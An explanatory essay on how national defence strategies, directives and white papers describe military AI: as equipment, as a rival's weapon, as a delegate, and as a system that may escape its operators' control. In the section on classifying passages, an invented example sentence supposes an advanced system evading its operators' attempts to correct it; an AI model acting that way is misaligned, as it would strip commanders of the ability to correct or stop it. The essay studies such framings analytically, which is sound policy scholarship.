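# How defence planning documents describe AI, as a tool and as an actor

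## Defence planning documents and the ways they can describe AI

A defence planning document is an official text that sets or guides a state's defence policy. The best-known kinds are national security strategies and defence white papers. Others include military AI strategies, weapons directives, defence laws, threat assessments and official foresight studies. *National Security Strategies, Emergent Powers and 'Sustaining Peace'* (2022) counted ninety-three countries and territories that had written a security strategy, a white paper or both by 2021, and all but four had made theirs public.

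For about twenty years, defence planning documents have described artificial intelligence (AI) in four main ways: as equipment that helps people do existing military work, as a weapon in a rival's hands, as a delegate that acts on a commander's authority, and as a system that may escape its operators' control. Taken in that order, the descriptions suggest that planners first treated AI as a tool and later as an actor, though this may be wrong. Testing it requires attention to each document's intended readers, since a defence ministry writes differently for the committee that votes its budget than for a rival's intelligence service.

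### Who issues the documents, and whom they bind

Statutes are the most binding of these documents, and the main one in the United States is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law in which Congress authorises defence programmes and attaches orders to them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. One of them, section 1535, requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI and on rivals' pursuit of it. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and asked it to meet only once a quarter. At the end of June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline for forming it. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees sometimes do more to signal congressional interest than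 to produce action.

A weapons directive is an order from a defence ministry to its own staff. The best known is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), often called by its number, 3000.09. It covers the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Outside a few exempt classes, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any autonomous system that is not a weapon, so it does not apply to an AI planning assistant in a headquarters. Directives are easier to change than laws. The first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was set to expire in November 2022 if nobody reissued or recertified it within five years. In June 2026 the president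 ordered another update within ninety days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Strategies carry more political weight than legal force. A national security strategy comes from the head of government and covers foreign, economic and military policy together. US presidents have been required to submit one to Congress since 1986. In *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, Chin, Skinner and Yoo (2023) place it above the defence and military strategies, though they acknowledge that a president may ignore it. Some strategies hardly look forward. The three describe Bill Clinton's last one, from December 2000, for example, as a "pat on the back" for work already done. Congress may support, reject or modify a strategy's priorities when it writes laws and approves funding, according to the Congressional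 Research Service's *National Defense Strategy* (2025).

One level down, the defence minister issues a defence strategy or, in many countries, a white paper, which sets priorities for the armed forces. In the United States, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) published the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). The secretary addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors, so it serves as guidance to subordinates. These documents differ by country in their detail and in who shapes them. In *How Nation-States Craft National Security Strategy Documents*, Stolberg (2012) compared five countries and found that Brazil's 2008 defence strategy was detailed enough for ministries to begin planning its execution, while in South Africa the legislature guided the white paper closely and civil society helped to shape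 it.

A military AI strategy is narrower. It sets out how a government's forces will acquire, use and govern AI, and few states have one. Yasmin Afina's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says a strategy can be used to raise money and staff, let the public oversee military AI, and reassure other states. A strategy has the authority of whoever signs it, and a statute overrides a memo where the two conflict. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memo that included the line "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of tighter security rules for contractors.

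Threat assessments and foresight studies are not binding. Intelligence or cabinet officials write threat assessments to rank dangers for ministers. A ministry's futures staff write foresight studies, such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* series, to imagine the world some decades ahead. The type of document can slant what it says. Stolberg admired the United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment, which feeds into its security strategy, but noted that a government working from it may come to frame its aims as risks to manage and neglect opportunities. Descriptions of AI can be slanted in the same way, since officials who have to list dangers will list AI as one, while those planning purchases will list it as something to buy. A 2010 procurement plan and a 2025 foresight study may therefore describe AI differently only because they are different types of document.

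### Public wording and private belief

Governments publish strategies for several audiences at once. Stolberg lists departments that need to know what their leaders want, legislators who must fund the strategy, voters and lobbies at home, and foreign readers, including states the government regards as threats. Allies also read these strategies closely. By April, Clapp and Engel (2026) were briefing members of the European Parliament on the US strategy published in January. Their paper, *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy*, covers details such as the strategy's treatment of Russia as a "manageable" threat.

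Because defence planning documents have several kinds of reader, one sentence can serve several purposes. A promise that humans will always stay in charge of military AI can both instruct a programme office and embarrass a rival, whatever its author believes. The political scientist Gannon compares security strategies to social media, where people rank their friendships in public. In 2015 Ukraine's defence ministry wrote of a long-term strategic partnership with the United States, but that year's US strategy mentioned Ukraine only once, in a general passage on international norms.

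Secrecy removes further material from the public documents. US law once required the president's strategy in both classified and unclassified form, as the U.S. Code (2015) still did. The later wording, in FindLaw's *Annual national security strategy report*, requires a classified report and only permits an unclassified summary. The defence strategy has followed a similar pattern. Mark Cancian and Chris Park explain in CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* that Congress wanted a classified original because it thought the public reviews had failed to spell out trade-offs. The public versions then shrank from an average of 86 pages to 18. The public 2026 strategy never mentions Taiwan, though classified interim guidance from March 2025 reportedly called defending the island against a Chinese seizure, alongside defending the homeland, the department's "sole pacing scenario".

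Texts on AI have the same gaps. The White House ordered a classified annex to its 2026 memorandum. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that after Directive 3000.09 was revised that year, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons go through its review.

Silence about loss of control in a public strategy does not prove that planners never discuss it, and a warning about it does not prove that they worry much. Still, *National Security Strategies, Emergent Powers and 'Sustaining Peace'* argues that both what governments include and what they leave out can reveal the commitments they wish to signal. An order with a deadline and a responsible official deserves more trust than a description, because carrying it out takes somebody's time and money, so it helps to look at the remedies in a document as well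 as the words it uses for AI.

### The basic terms

Officials define AI in different ways. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon defined it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The White House's 2026 memorandum uses a statutory definition, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. Because people set the goals under the statutory definition, it describes a tool somewhat better than an actor.

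Autonomy is the capacity to carry out a function without an operator directing it at the time. It describes individual functions, so a drone may navigate by itself and still need a person to choose the target. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) criticise people for calling a whole system autonomous when only a function is, as though the machine governed itself. How autonomously a system operates also depends on policy as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.

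An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's definition, given in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The US standard for such weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require manual control of each engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns on the issue, noticed that in 2023 officials had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition. The substance did not change, because the same officials defined an operator as a person. New wording in these documents therefore does not necessarily reflect a new outlook.

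An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. It need not be a weapon. An agent might collate intelligence reports, draft a plan of attack and send out the orders. The contractor Scale AI promotes something close to this as "agentic warfare". According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall among the Pentagon's categories, which officials built around individual weapons.

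Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Congress used the term in section 1535 without defining it, which leaves the steering committee to decide what kind of AI it is preparing for.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Both conditions must hold, so if a missile veers off course and its crew destroys it in flight, the missile has malfunctioned, but the crew has not lost control of it in this sense. In its 2026 memorandum, the White House defined the opposite property, controllability, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum's list of definitions does not include loss of control.

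### Three questions for telling the descriptions apart

Readers can sort most passages by who acts in the sentence, the danger named, and the remedy ordered. Each way of describing AI typically has its own combination of actor, danger and remedy.

| Description | Who acts | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as equipment | People, using AI | Slow, costly or inaccurate work | Buy it, test it, train people to use it |
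| AI as a rival's weapon | Another state, through its AI | Falling behind that state | Build better AI, or counter theirs |
| AI as a delegate | AI, on a commander's authority | Action beyond that authority, or action for which nobody answers | Limits, approval, supervision |
| AI as a system that may escape control | AI, against its operators' intent | Operators cannot correct or stop it | Containment, restriction, proof of control before use |

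Grammar alone doesn't reliably show whether a document treats AI as a tool or an actor, so it has to be read together with the danger and the remedy the document describes. When the White House wrote in 2026 that AI "can help protect our warfighters", it made AI the subject of the verb but still treated it as equipment, since the danger in that passage comes from enemies and the remedy is faster adoption. Official prose can also leave out who is acting. "AI will be leveraged across the force" doesn't mention the soldiers who will use the AI, so the reader has to infer them.

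Four invented sentences illustrate the test. The first is "Mechanics will use AI to predict engine failures, because late repairs keep aircraft on the ground." The mechanics act, the danger is an idle aircraft, and the remedy is to use the software, so the sentence describes AI as equipment. The second is "Our adversaries are building AI to out-think our commanders, and we must field better AI first." Here another state acts and the remedy is a race, so the sentence describes AI as a rival's weapon. In the third, a naval planner might write, "The system will intercept incoming missiles within limits that the captain sets, so that no shot goes beyond the captain's intent." The machine fires on the captain's behalf, and the limits keep authority with the captain, so the sentence describes AI as a delegate. The fourth is the hardest to imagine in a procurement plan: "An advanced system may evade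 its operators' attempts to correct it, so no unit will connect one to a live network until testers have shown that they can shut it down." Here the AI acts against its operators, and the remedy is to hold it back until someone has proved that control will work.

A fifth sentence is harder to classify: "Commanders must be able to shut down any system that departs from its orders." It describes a delegate, since only a delegate can depart from orders and an off-switch is an ordinary way to supervise one. But a system that departs from its orders is also acting against its operators' intent, which is half of the definition of loss of control. The other half depends on whether the switch might fail, which the author has not said. The same ambiguity appears in real texts, such as the 2023 directive, where the Department of Defense's ethical principles include the ability to "disengage or deactivate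 deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That clause could be read as an early sign of worry about runaway AI or as a safety catch of the kind that engineers fit to any dangerous machine. The fair way to score such a passage is to enter it under both descriptions, then look in the surrounding paragraphs for any sign that the author doubted the switch would work.

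## The view of AI as equipment that improves existing forces

In the first of the four descriptions, AI is equipment meant to make existing military work faster, cheaper or less dangerous. On this view, an officer who uses software to plan a convoy or find a target is clearly responsible for the result, as a gunner is for where the shells land. Planners first made the arguments about speed, cost and safety when writing about uncrewed aircraft, years before they wrote much about AI by name.

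### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) describes uncrewed aircraft as a "new class of military tools". It justifies them with the old saying that they suit "dull, dirty, or dangerous" missions, and gives historical examples of each.

Officials chose the 1999 Kosovo war as their example of dull work. Crews of B-2 bombers flew thirty-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia, and their commanders worried most about fatigue. By 2005, crews in the United States working four-hour shifts had kept Predator drones over Afghanistan and Iraq almost continuously for nearly two years. The example of dirty work was sampling nuclear clouds. The US Air Force and Navy used uncrewed planes for this from 1946 to 1948, after which the Air Force decided that pilots in sixty-pound lead suits could do it. Some of those pilots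 died, either because the suits trapped them after a crash or from the long-term effects of radiation. The example of dangerous work was spy flights. The United States stopped flying crewed reconnaissance over Soviet territory after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The loss of seven uncrewed US aircraft over China between 1965 and 1971 went almost unnoticed.

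In each case the machine takes the physical risk while people still make the judgements. The roadmap describes dangers of the same kind, such as losing aircrew or having an enemy jam or hijack the radio link. One of its nine goals was a secure, standard way for crews to command any weapons on board.

*Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the same roadmap as a forecast of "near-sentient robots" that would carry out long-range strikes and even fight other aircraft. But only one of the roadmap's nine goals called for autonomous behaviour, and that goal was for aircraft to see and avoid other traffic. The 2007 roadmap also covered ground and sea vehicles. Sirak, reporting on it for *Defense Daily*, noted that commanders ranked reconnaissance first among the jobs they wanted uncrewed machines to do.

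### Tired analysts and scarce operators

Military reconnaissance was producing more video than people could study. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" in search of a single target. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) quotes his remark alongside proposals for software that would flag changes in a scene, recognise targets, or pick out a face or a voice. It also calls for fewer operators, because the growing unmanned fleet was straining the workforce, and treats affordability as at least as important as schedule and performance.

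The roadmap's planners reasoned that if software handled the routine steps, the operator could "work the mission" rather than "work the system". They sorted machines into four levels of autonomy. At the first, a person makes every decision. At the second, a person switches particular functions on and off. At the third, a person supervises while the machine starts some actions itself within its assigned tasks. At the fourth, the machine turns goals set by a person into tasks and carries them out alone, and the planners admitted that anyone trying to step in might face long delays. For decisions to fire, they placed every armed uncrewed system of the day at the first level. The planners called the technology autonomy and used "AI" to mean airspace integration, the problem of getting drones permission to fly among civilian aircraft.

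### From autonomous machines to human-machine teams

A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and found them unhelpful to designers. The task force objected that such schemes draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that they imply a machine stays at one level for a whole mission, when its functions may be at different levels at the same moment.

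The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly which mental work falls to the person and which to the computer. They should decide this for each user, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. They should also state the trade-offs of each choice. Software that gives the best answer in expected conditions, for example, may become brittle, meaning that it copes badly with conditions its designers did not foresee. In this approach, called human-machine teaming, engineers design for the people and the software as one system and judge it by what they can do together. The board wrote that autonomy's true value was "to extend and complement human capability", not to replace people.

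Teaming is the strongest form of the equipment view because it can include complex machines. The task force expected software to sort intelligence, draft plans and coordinate units, and all of that can still count as equipment if designers limit what the software may do and a person supervises it. Its members complained that the word "autonomy" conjures up "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action", and they thought this picture was slowing the adoption of useful systems. They therefore treated loss of control as a misunderstanding for officials to correct. The dangers they took seriously were poor design, brittle software and operators who did not trust their machines. They also wrote of tasks "delegated to the computer", so the study already described AI as a delegate in places, though it is mostly about equipment.

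The board's reports are only advisory, but the Pentagon's research group on autonomy, the Autonomy Community of Interest (2015), began a briefing with the board's framework and its definition of autonomy.

By then teaming had also entered strategy, through the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers, as the United States had done with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a third offset strategy, with China and Russia in mind. His deputy, Robert Work, favoured pairing people with computers. Work liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers.

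In a second study, published in 2016, the Defense Science Board credited autonomy with keeping more troops out of harm's way, making decisions better and faster, and enabling missions that would otherwise be impossible. The last benefit fits the equipment description slightly less well, since a tool that makes new missions possible does more than improve old ones. The board also conceded "potential perils". According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), it responded by pointing to the Pentagon's 2012 weapons directive, which requires assurance that a system will perform as intended and resist "unintended loss of control, capture, or compromise by the adversary". Loss of control appears in that list, alongside capture, as a fault that engineers can design against.

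### Project Maven and the 2018 strategy

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up a team to speed up its use of machine learning, and the team's work became known as Project Maven. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in large quantities of battlefield data, at first in partnership with Google and later under the software company Palantir. Its purpose matched Cartwright's request for software that could watch the video in place of people.

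*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (Gray and Ertan, 2021) distinguishes two waves of AI. In the first, experts write down their knowledge as if-then rules and the computer follows them. In the second, a program finds statistical patterns in examples, such as labelled photographs of missile bases, and uses them to classify new pictures. No one writes these patterns down as rules, so people cannot check them by reading them.

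The Pentagon's AI strategy, written in 2018 and published in summary early the next year, extended the approach to the whole department. It gives everyday examples, such as predicting when parts will fail, keeping supplies moving, operating equipment more safely, cutting paperwork, and helping commanders understand a situation. Mishra and colleagues note that the US military was already using AI for logistics in the 1990s, when it planned the transport of troops and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. The main danger described in the 2018 strategy is slow adoption, which would leave the forces with obsolete systems. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending rose from just over $600 million in 2016 to about $1.8 billion in 2024, with more than 685 active projects.

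### London, Paris, Brussels and Delhi

British governments have described AI in much the same way. The Defence AI Strategy of 2022 set out plans to adopt AI "at pace and scale", and a companion policy covered its safe and responsible use. *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, the government's announcement of money under the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, promised that drones and lasers would protect troops and warships, and set aside more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. According to the House of Lords Library, the review envisages the army, navy and air force all operating a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. The review also called for the ministry to automate at least a fifth of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028.

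The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets a budget for carrying out the review and calls AI "a core enabler of military power and institutional effectiveness". It allots £100 million to a task force that will use AI for planning, drone swarms, intelligence and awareness of the electromagnetic environment. Another £100 million goes mainly to software that supports decisions across the ministry, £80 million goes to software for land commanders, and £20 million goes to AI that sorts underwater surveillance data. These four items total £300 million, about 0.1% of the £298 billion in the four-year plan. The true share is larger because bigger items, such as the £1.8 billion network that will link sensors to weapons, also contain AI.

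The ministry stresses the danger that adversaries will adopt AI faster, and gives less space to the danger of faulty AI. In an open letter three weeks earlier, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), the defence secretary and his most senior officials asked staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use". The plan promises later policies on "Dependable AI" and responsible use, and presents them as a way to keep the trust of staff, government and society. Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and the ministry now labels the plan online as the work of the previous government. But Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, judge that the new government has strengthened its commitment to AI in defence.

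Gray and Ertan found that, as of January 2021, France and the United States were the only NATO members with a strategy devoted to defence AI. The French armed forces ministry had published its strategy in September 2019. A ministry task force proposed using AI for planning, intelligence, combat in which platforms share data, robotics, cyber defence, logistics and administration. Its members worried about systems that commanders could not trust and about dependence on foreign suppliers, which is less of a concern for the United States because most of those suppliers are based there. Florence Parly, the minister, had said in spring 2019 that France would not leave decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine.

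NATO treated AI as equipment that allies would have to use together. Gray and Ertan warned that members who develop AI separately may struggle to share data and applications in joint operations. The strategy the allies adopted in October 2021 therefore relies on common standards, including six principles of responsible use. When they revised it in July 2024, they took account of generative AI, called for an alliance-wide testing network, and gave more attention to hostile uses such as disinformation.

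India's defence minister presented 75 military AI products in July 2022, for uses including surveillance, supply chains and speech analysis. Two years later the armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating such products on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. It addresses the risk that a product will prove unreliable or that an enemy will tamper with it.

### Responsible AI as quality control

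If AI is equipment, the natural safeguard is the one that armed forces already apply to equipment: they test it, keep records, train the users and make somebody answer for it. The five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 largely follow this pattern. Mishra and colleagues summarise what each one asks for:

- *Responsible*: people take adequate care in developing and using AI.
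- *Equitable*: developers minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the staff who operate a system have the skills and methods they need to deploy it.
- *Reliable*: developers define what a system is for, then test and monitor it across those uses.
- *Governable*: developers look for unintended consequences in advance and build in a way to deactivate the system.

Most of these principles resemble existing practice in helicopter programmes. The manufacturer states the conditions in which the aircraft may fly, inspectors test it in those conditions, mechanics log every repair, and an officer signs for the aircraft. Only the principle on bias lacks a close equivalent, because a rotor blade does not learn from examples as an image classifier does. If a classifier's examples come mostly from one region's roads, it may mistake another region's lorries for military vehicles.

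The British, NATO and Indian lists of principles overlap with the American one, but Mishra and colleagues suspect that the shared vocabulary is misleading and expect governments to put the same words into practice quite differently. They note that China had no formal set of principles, but in 2022 its diplomats gave the United Nations a paper with general commitments to safety and control.

### How learned systems fail

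Critics of the comparison with ordinary equipment argue that learned systems fail differently. A worn pump usually leaks or vibrates before it breaks, engineers know roughly how long it will last, and the rest of the fleet keeps running without it. A neural network fails on inputs unlike its training examples, often without any sign of failure. Every copy is identical, so a scene that causes an error in one will cause it in all of them, and an enemy who discovers such a scene can stage it.

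In its 2011 roadmap, the US Department of Defense warned that algorithms may "fail, and fail badly" in situations they were not programmed for, since a machine cannot reconsider a problem in the light of what its commander wants. The warning was about programmed systems, and this brittleness is older than machine learning. The Defense Science Board linked deaths from friendly fire to the new ways of failing that automation brings, and cited research on the Patriot air defence missile. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq, which ran on conventional software, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The objection specific to machine learning therefore has to be narrower than brittleness in general. Learned systems follow rules that nobody can read, and they depend on whatever data their developers happened to collect.

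That makes testing harder. A system with an error rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in ten thousand trials, testers therefore need about thirty thousand trials without an error. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, as it would for a pump. Engineers can list what affects a pump, such as heat, pressure and dust, but nobody has a complete list of what might confuse an image classifier. If developers retrain the system on new data, the old trials are no longer strong evidence and the testers have to start again.

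Defenders of the equipment view reply that testing can be adapted, and the 2011 planners had already outlined how. They asked for new ways to check that software meets its specification and serves its purpose, records that let people audit a machine's behaviour, and hostile "red teams" to search for bad behaviour in realistic conditions. They accepted that no process could guarantee error-free operation, so they also asked for safeguards to limit the damage from failures. The UK Ministry of Defence now plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, assurance tools that can evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

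The reply is convincing for narrow systems. If a classifier looks for one type of vehicle, in one kind of terrain, from a known range of heights, testers can sample those conditions thoroughly. The American principle of reliability assumes a system like this, because it requires developers to define the uses first. General-purpose models are harder to test because their appeal lies in uses that nobody defined in advance, which leaves testers without a clear specification.

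In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because the wars in progress were too urgent. In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson were still urging the British government to make testing mandatory. Pressure for speed, of the kind in the US strategy memo of January 2026, makes it tempting to skip testing again.

Holding the user accountable has limits too. The 2011 planners warned that autonomy can lead to "a loss of human attention to vital oversight". Cole and Wilkinson cite an American strike on a school in the Iran war, in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target, the data were allegedly out of date, and human reviewers missed the error. If those reports are right, old data were at least part of the cause, a problem that predates AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after, by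 the US government's account, intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps. The equipment view can explain that sort of mistake, because somebody should have checked the map. It is less adequate when a reviewer approves so many machine suggestions a day that there is no time to examine any of them. The law and the principles would still hold that reviewer responsible, but the check that justified doing so would no longer take place.

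## The view of AI as a weapon in a rival's hands

A commander who gives reviewers time to check an AI's suggestions will make fewer mistakes, but may act later than an enemy who skips the check. Planners who describe AI as a rival's weapon worry mostly about this delay.

### How a lead could grow

The best argument for this view is that an advantage in AI may compound. Suppose two navies have similar ships and missiles, but one has software that finds targets and proposes a response in two minutes, while the other needs ten. The faster navy can fire while the other is still working out what it has seen, and the ships it sinks early can't fight later in the battle. A modest lead in software could therefore decide the outcome.

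A lead in AI might also grow in peacetime. Forces that use AI widely collect more examples for training the next version, and engineers with better AI write software and design chips faster. In this argument, the lead widens because being ahead makes a state improve faster. If AI instead doubles in capability every twelve months in both states and one is six months ahead, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose two states start equal, but one uses its AI to speed up its research and doubles its capability every ten months, while the other still needs twelve. After five years the first has doubled six times and the second five, so the first is twice as capable. After ten years it is four times as capable. Nobody can measure military AI this precisely, but a planner who thinks being ahead speeds up improvement has reason to fear even a short delay, since later spending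 may not close the gap.

*The Very Long Game*, a comparison of defence AI in twenty-five countries, gives some reason to doubt that AI will decide wars. Online services improve with use because their customers constantly supply data. Armed forces have much less data, and it describes past operations, which may not resemble the next war. The comparison also found that governments were vague about what they want from defence AI, and that most hoped to do their present tasks better. That would be an odd way to prepare for a technology that decides wars, though people who expect AI to do so could answer that general staffs were vague about aircraft in 1910.

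### The American documents

In the public summary of its 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as its main concern. It listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that would let the United States win future wars, and promised to invest in them broadly. But because much of the new technology would come from commercial firms, the Pentagon expected its competitors to get it too and erode the advantage that American forces had come to expect. In its AI strategy that year, the Pentagon warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI was eroding that advantage.

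By 2022 the Pentagon was calling China its "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures its own plans. Yet that year's National Defense Strategy set out modest plans for AI. It listed "trusted" AI among the technologies that companies were already bringing to market, where the department planned to be a "fast-follower". That approach does not involve racing to invent the technology, though the department may still have been racing to put it into service.

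The fullest American statement of the view of AI as a rival's weapon came between the two strategies, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, the champion of the Third Offset, was his deputy. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They argued that people alone would be too slow to stop drone swarms, missile salvos or automated cyberattacks, so defending without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". They wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025, federal funding for non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion, and a lead of at least two generations over China in chips. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because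 they expected Russia and China to ignore one. But they recommended that Washington affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Moscow and Beijing.

The idea of a secure American lead weakened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones and let anyone download it. Congress responded in the defence act passed that December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more broadly. The defence secretary may waive the ban case by case, for instance for research, evaluation or counterintelligence. Section 6604 orders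 the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems, and section 6601 tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states.

The ban addresses a different danger from that of falling behind. An inferior model can still leak what its users type or carry a hidden flaw, and building a better one would not prevent either. The ban is also a firmer remedy than a promise to invest, because it requires an official to find the software and delete it.

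### The Chinese documents

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan begins by noting that the main developed countries had made AI a major strategy for national competitiveness and security, and it acknowledges that China lagged in original research and high-end chips. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry and research, but a short military passage calls for civilian and military researchers to share their results so that AI can support command decisions, wargaming and equipment.

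The Chinese military expects a kind of war it calls intelligentised warfare, in which AI is central to sensing, command and combat. Chinese theorists present it as the latest of three stages, after mechanised war, which depended on engines and armour, and informatised war, which depended on networks, sensors and precise missiles. In the third stage, they expect the two sides to use algorithms to compete to understand the battlefield first, while uncrewed systems do more of the fighting and each side tries to confuse the other's commanders. Xi Jinping called for faster progress in military AI at the party congress of October 2017. Mishra and colleagues note that in 2020 the leadership affirmed "intelligentization" as one strand of its plan to modernise the forces by 2035.

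In the defence white paper of July 2019, Chinese officials wrote that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", but acknowledged that their army had not finished mechanising and urgently needed better information systems. They warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap between their forces and the best militaries. They also accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and pursuing absolute military superiority through technological innovation.

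Each government therefore points to the other to justify spending more and moving faster. American officials cite the 2030 target and the doctrine of intelligentised warfare, and Chinese officials cite American strategies, budgets and weapons programmes. The Pentagon worries about losing its lead, while the Chinese military worries about never catching up.

In November 2025 Beijing published a white paper on arms control that groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as a field that needs international governance. Chinese diplomats had already urged major powers at the United Nations not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and the paper likewise calls for restraint, mostly by other countries. That position fits poorly with the orders to the Chinese military, although China also has AI safety frameworks that address dangers other than American power.

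### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Western officials and scholars have quoted the line ever since, and Mishra and colleagues open their study with it. Those who quote it rarely mention that Putin also called a monopoly undesirable and said Russia would share its knowledge.

The Russian strategies are less dramatic. The national AI strategy that Putin approved in October 2019 deals mainly with research, data, hardware and training, and contains almost nothing about weapons. In it, officials described Russia's rivals mainly as the leading companies in the world market, and accused them of entrenching their dominance and raising barriers to others. Putin approved a revision in February 2024, after sanctions had cut Russian buyers off from many advanced chips. In the 2021 National Security Strategy, officials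 treated technological leadership as a key factor in national security and proposed using AI to protect information systems. *The Very Long Game* nevertheless groups Russia with the United States and China as countries whose approach to defence AI starts from a threat. The public strategies support this only partly, because Russia's military plans for AI are mostly in other papers.

### Japan and the revision due in December 2026

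The Japanese cabinet adopted three linked security documents on 16 December 2022. The *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) calls China's conduct the greatest strategic challenge Japan has faced, and lists struggles for leadership in advanced technologies among the country's security problems. The *National Defense Strategy* (2022) is more specific about AI. It describes China as strengthening its forces "on the premise of unmanned assets employing artificial intelligence", and quotes China's slogan about intelligentisation.

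The government is replacing all three documents years ahead of schedule, but had not published the new versions by 5 December 2026. China Central Television's *Japan Plans to Revise Its "Three Security Documents" This Year* (2026) reported that day that Tokyo was aiming for 18 December, and Brookings' *Japan's national security* also gives December as the expected month. Any account of what the new versions contain therefore rests on briefings, drafts and leaks.

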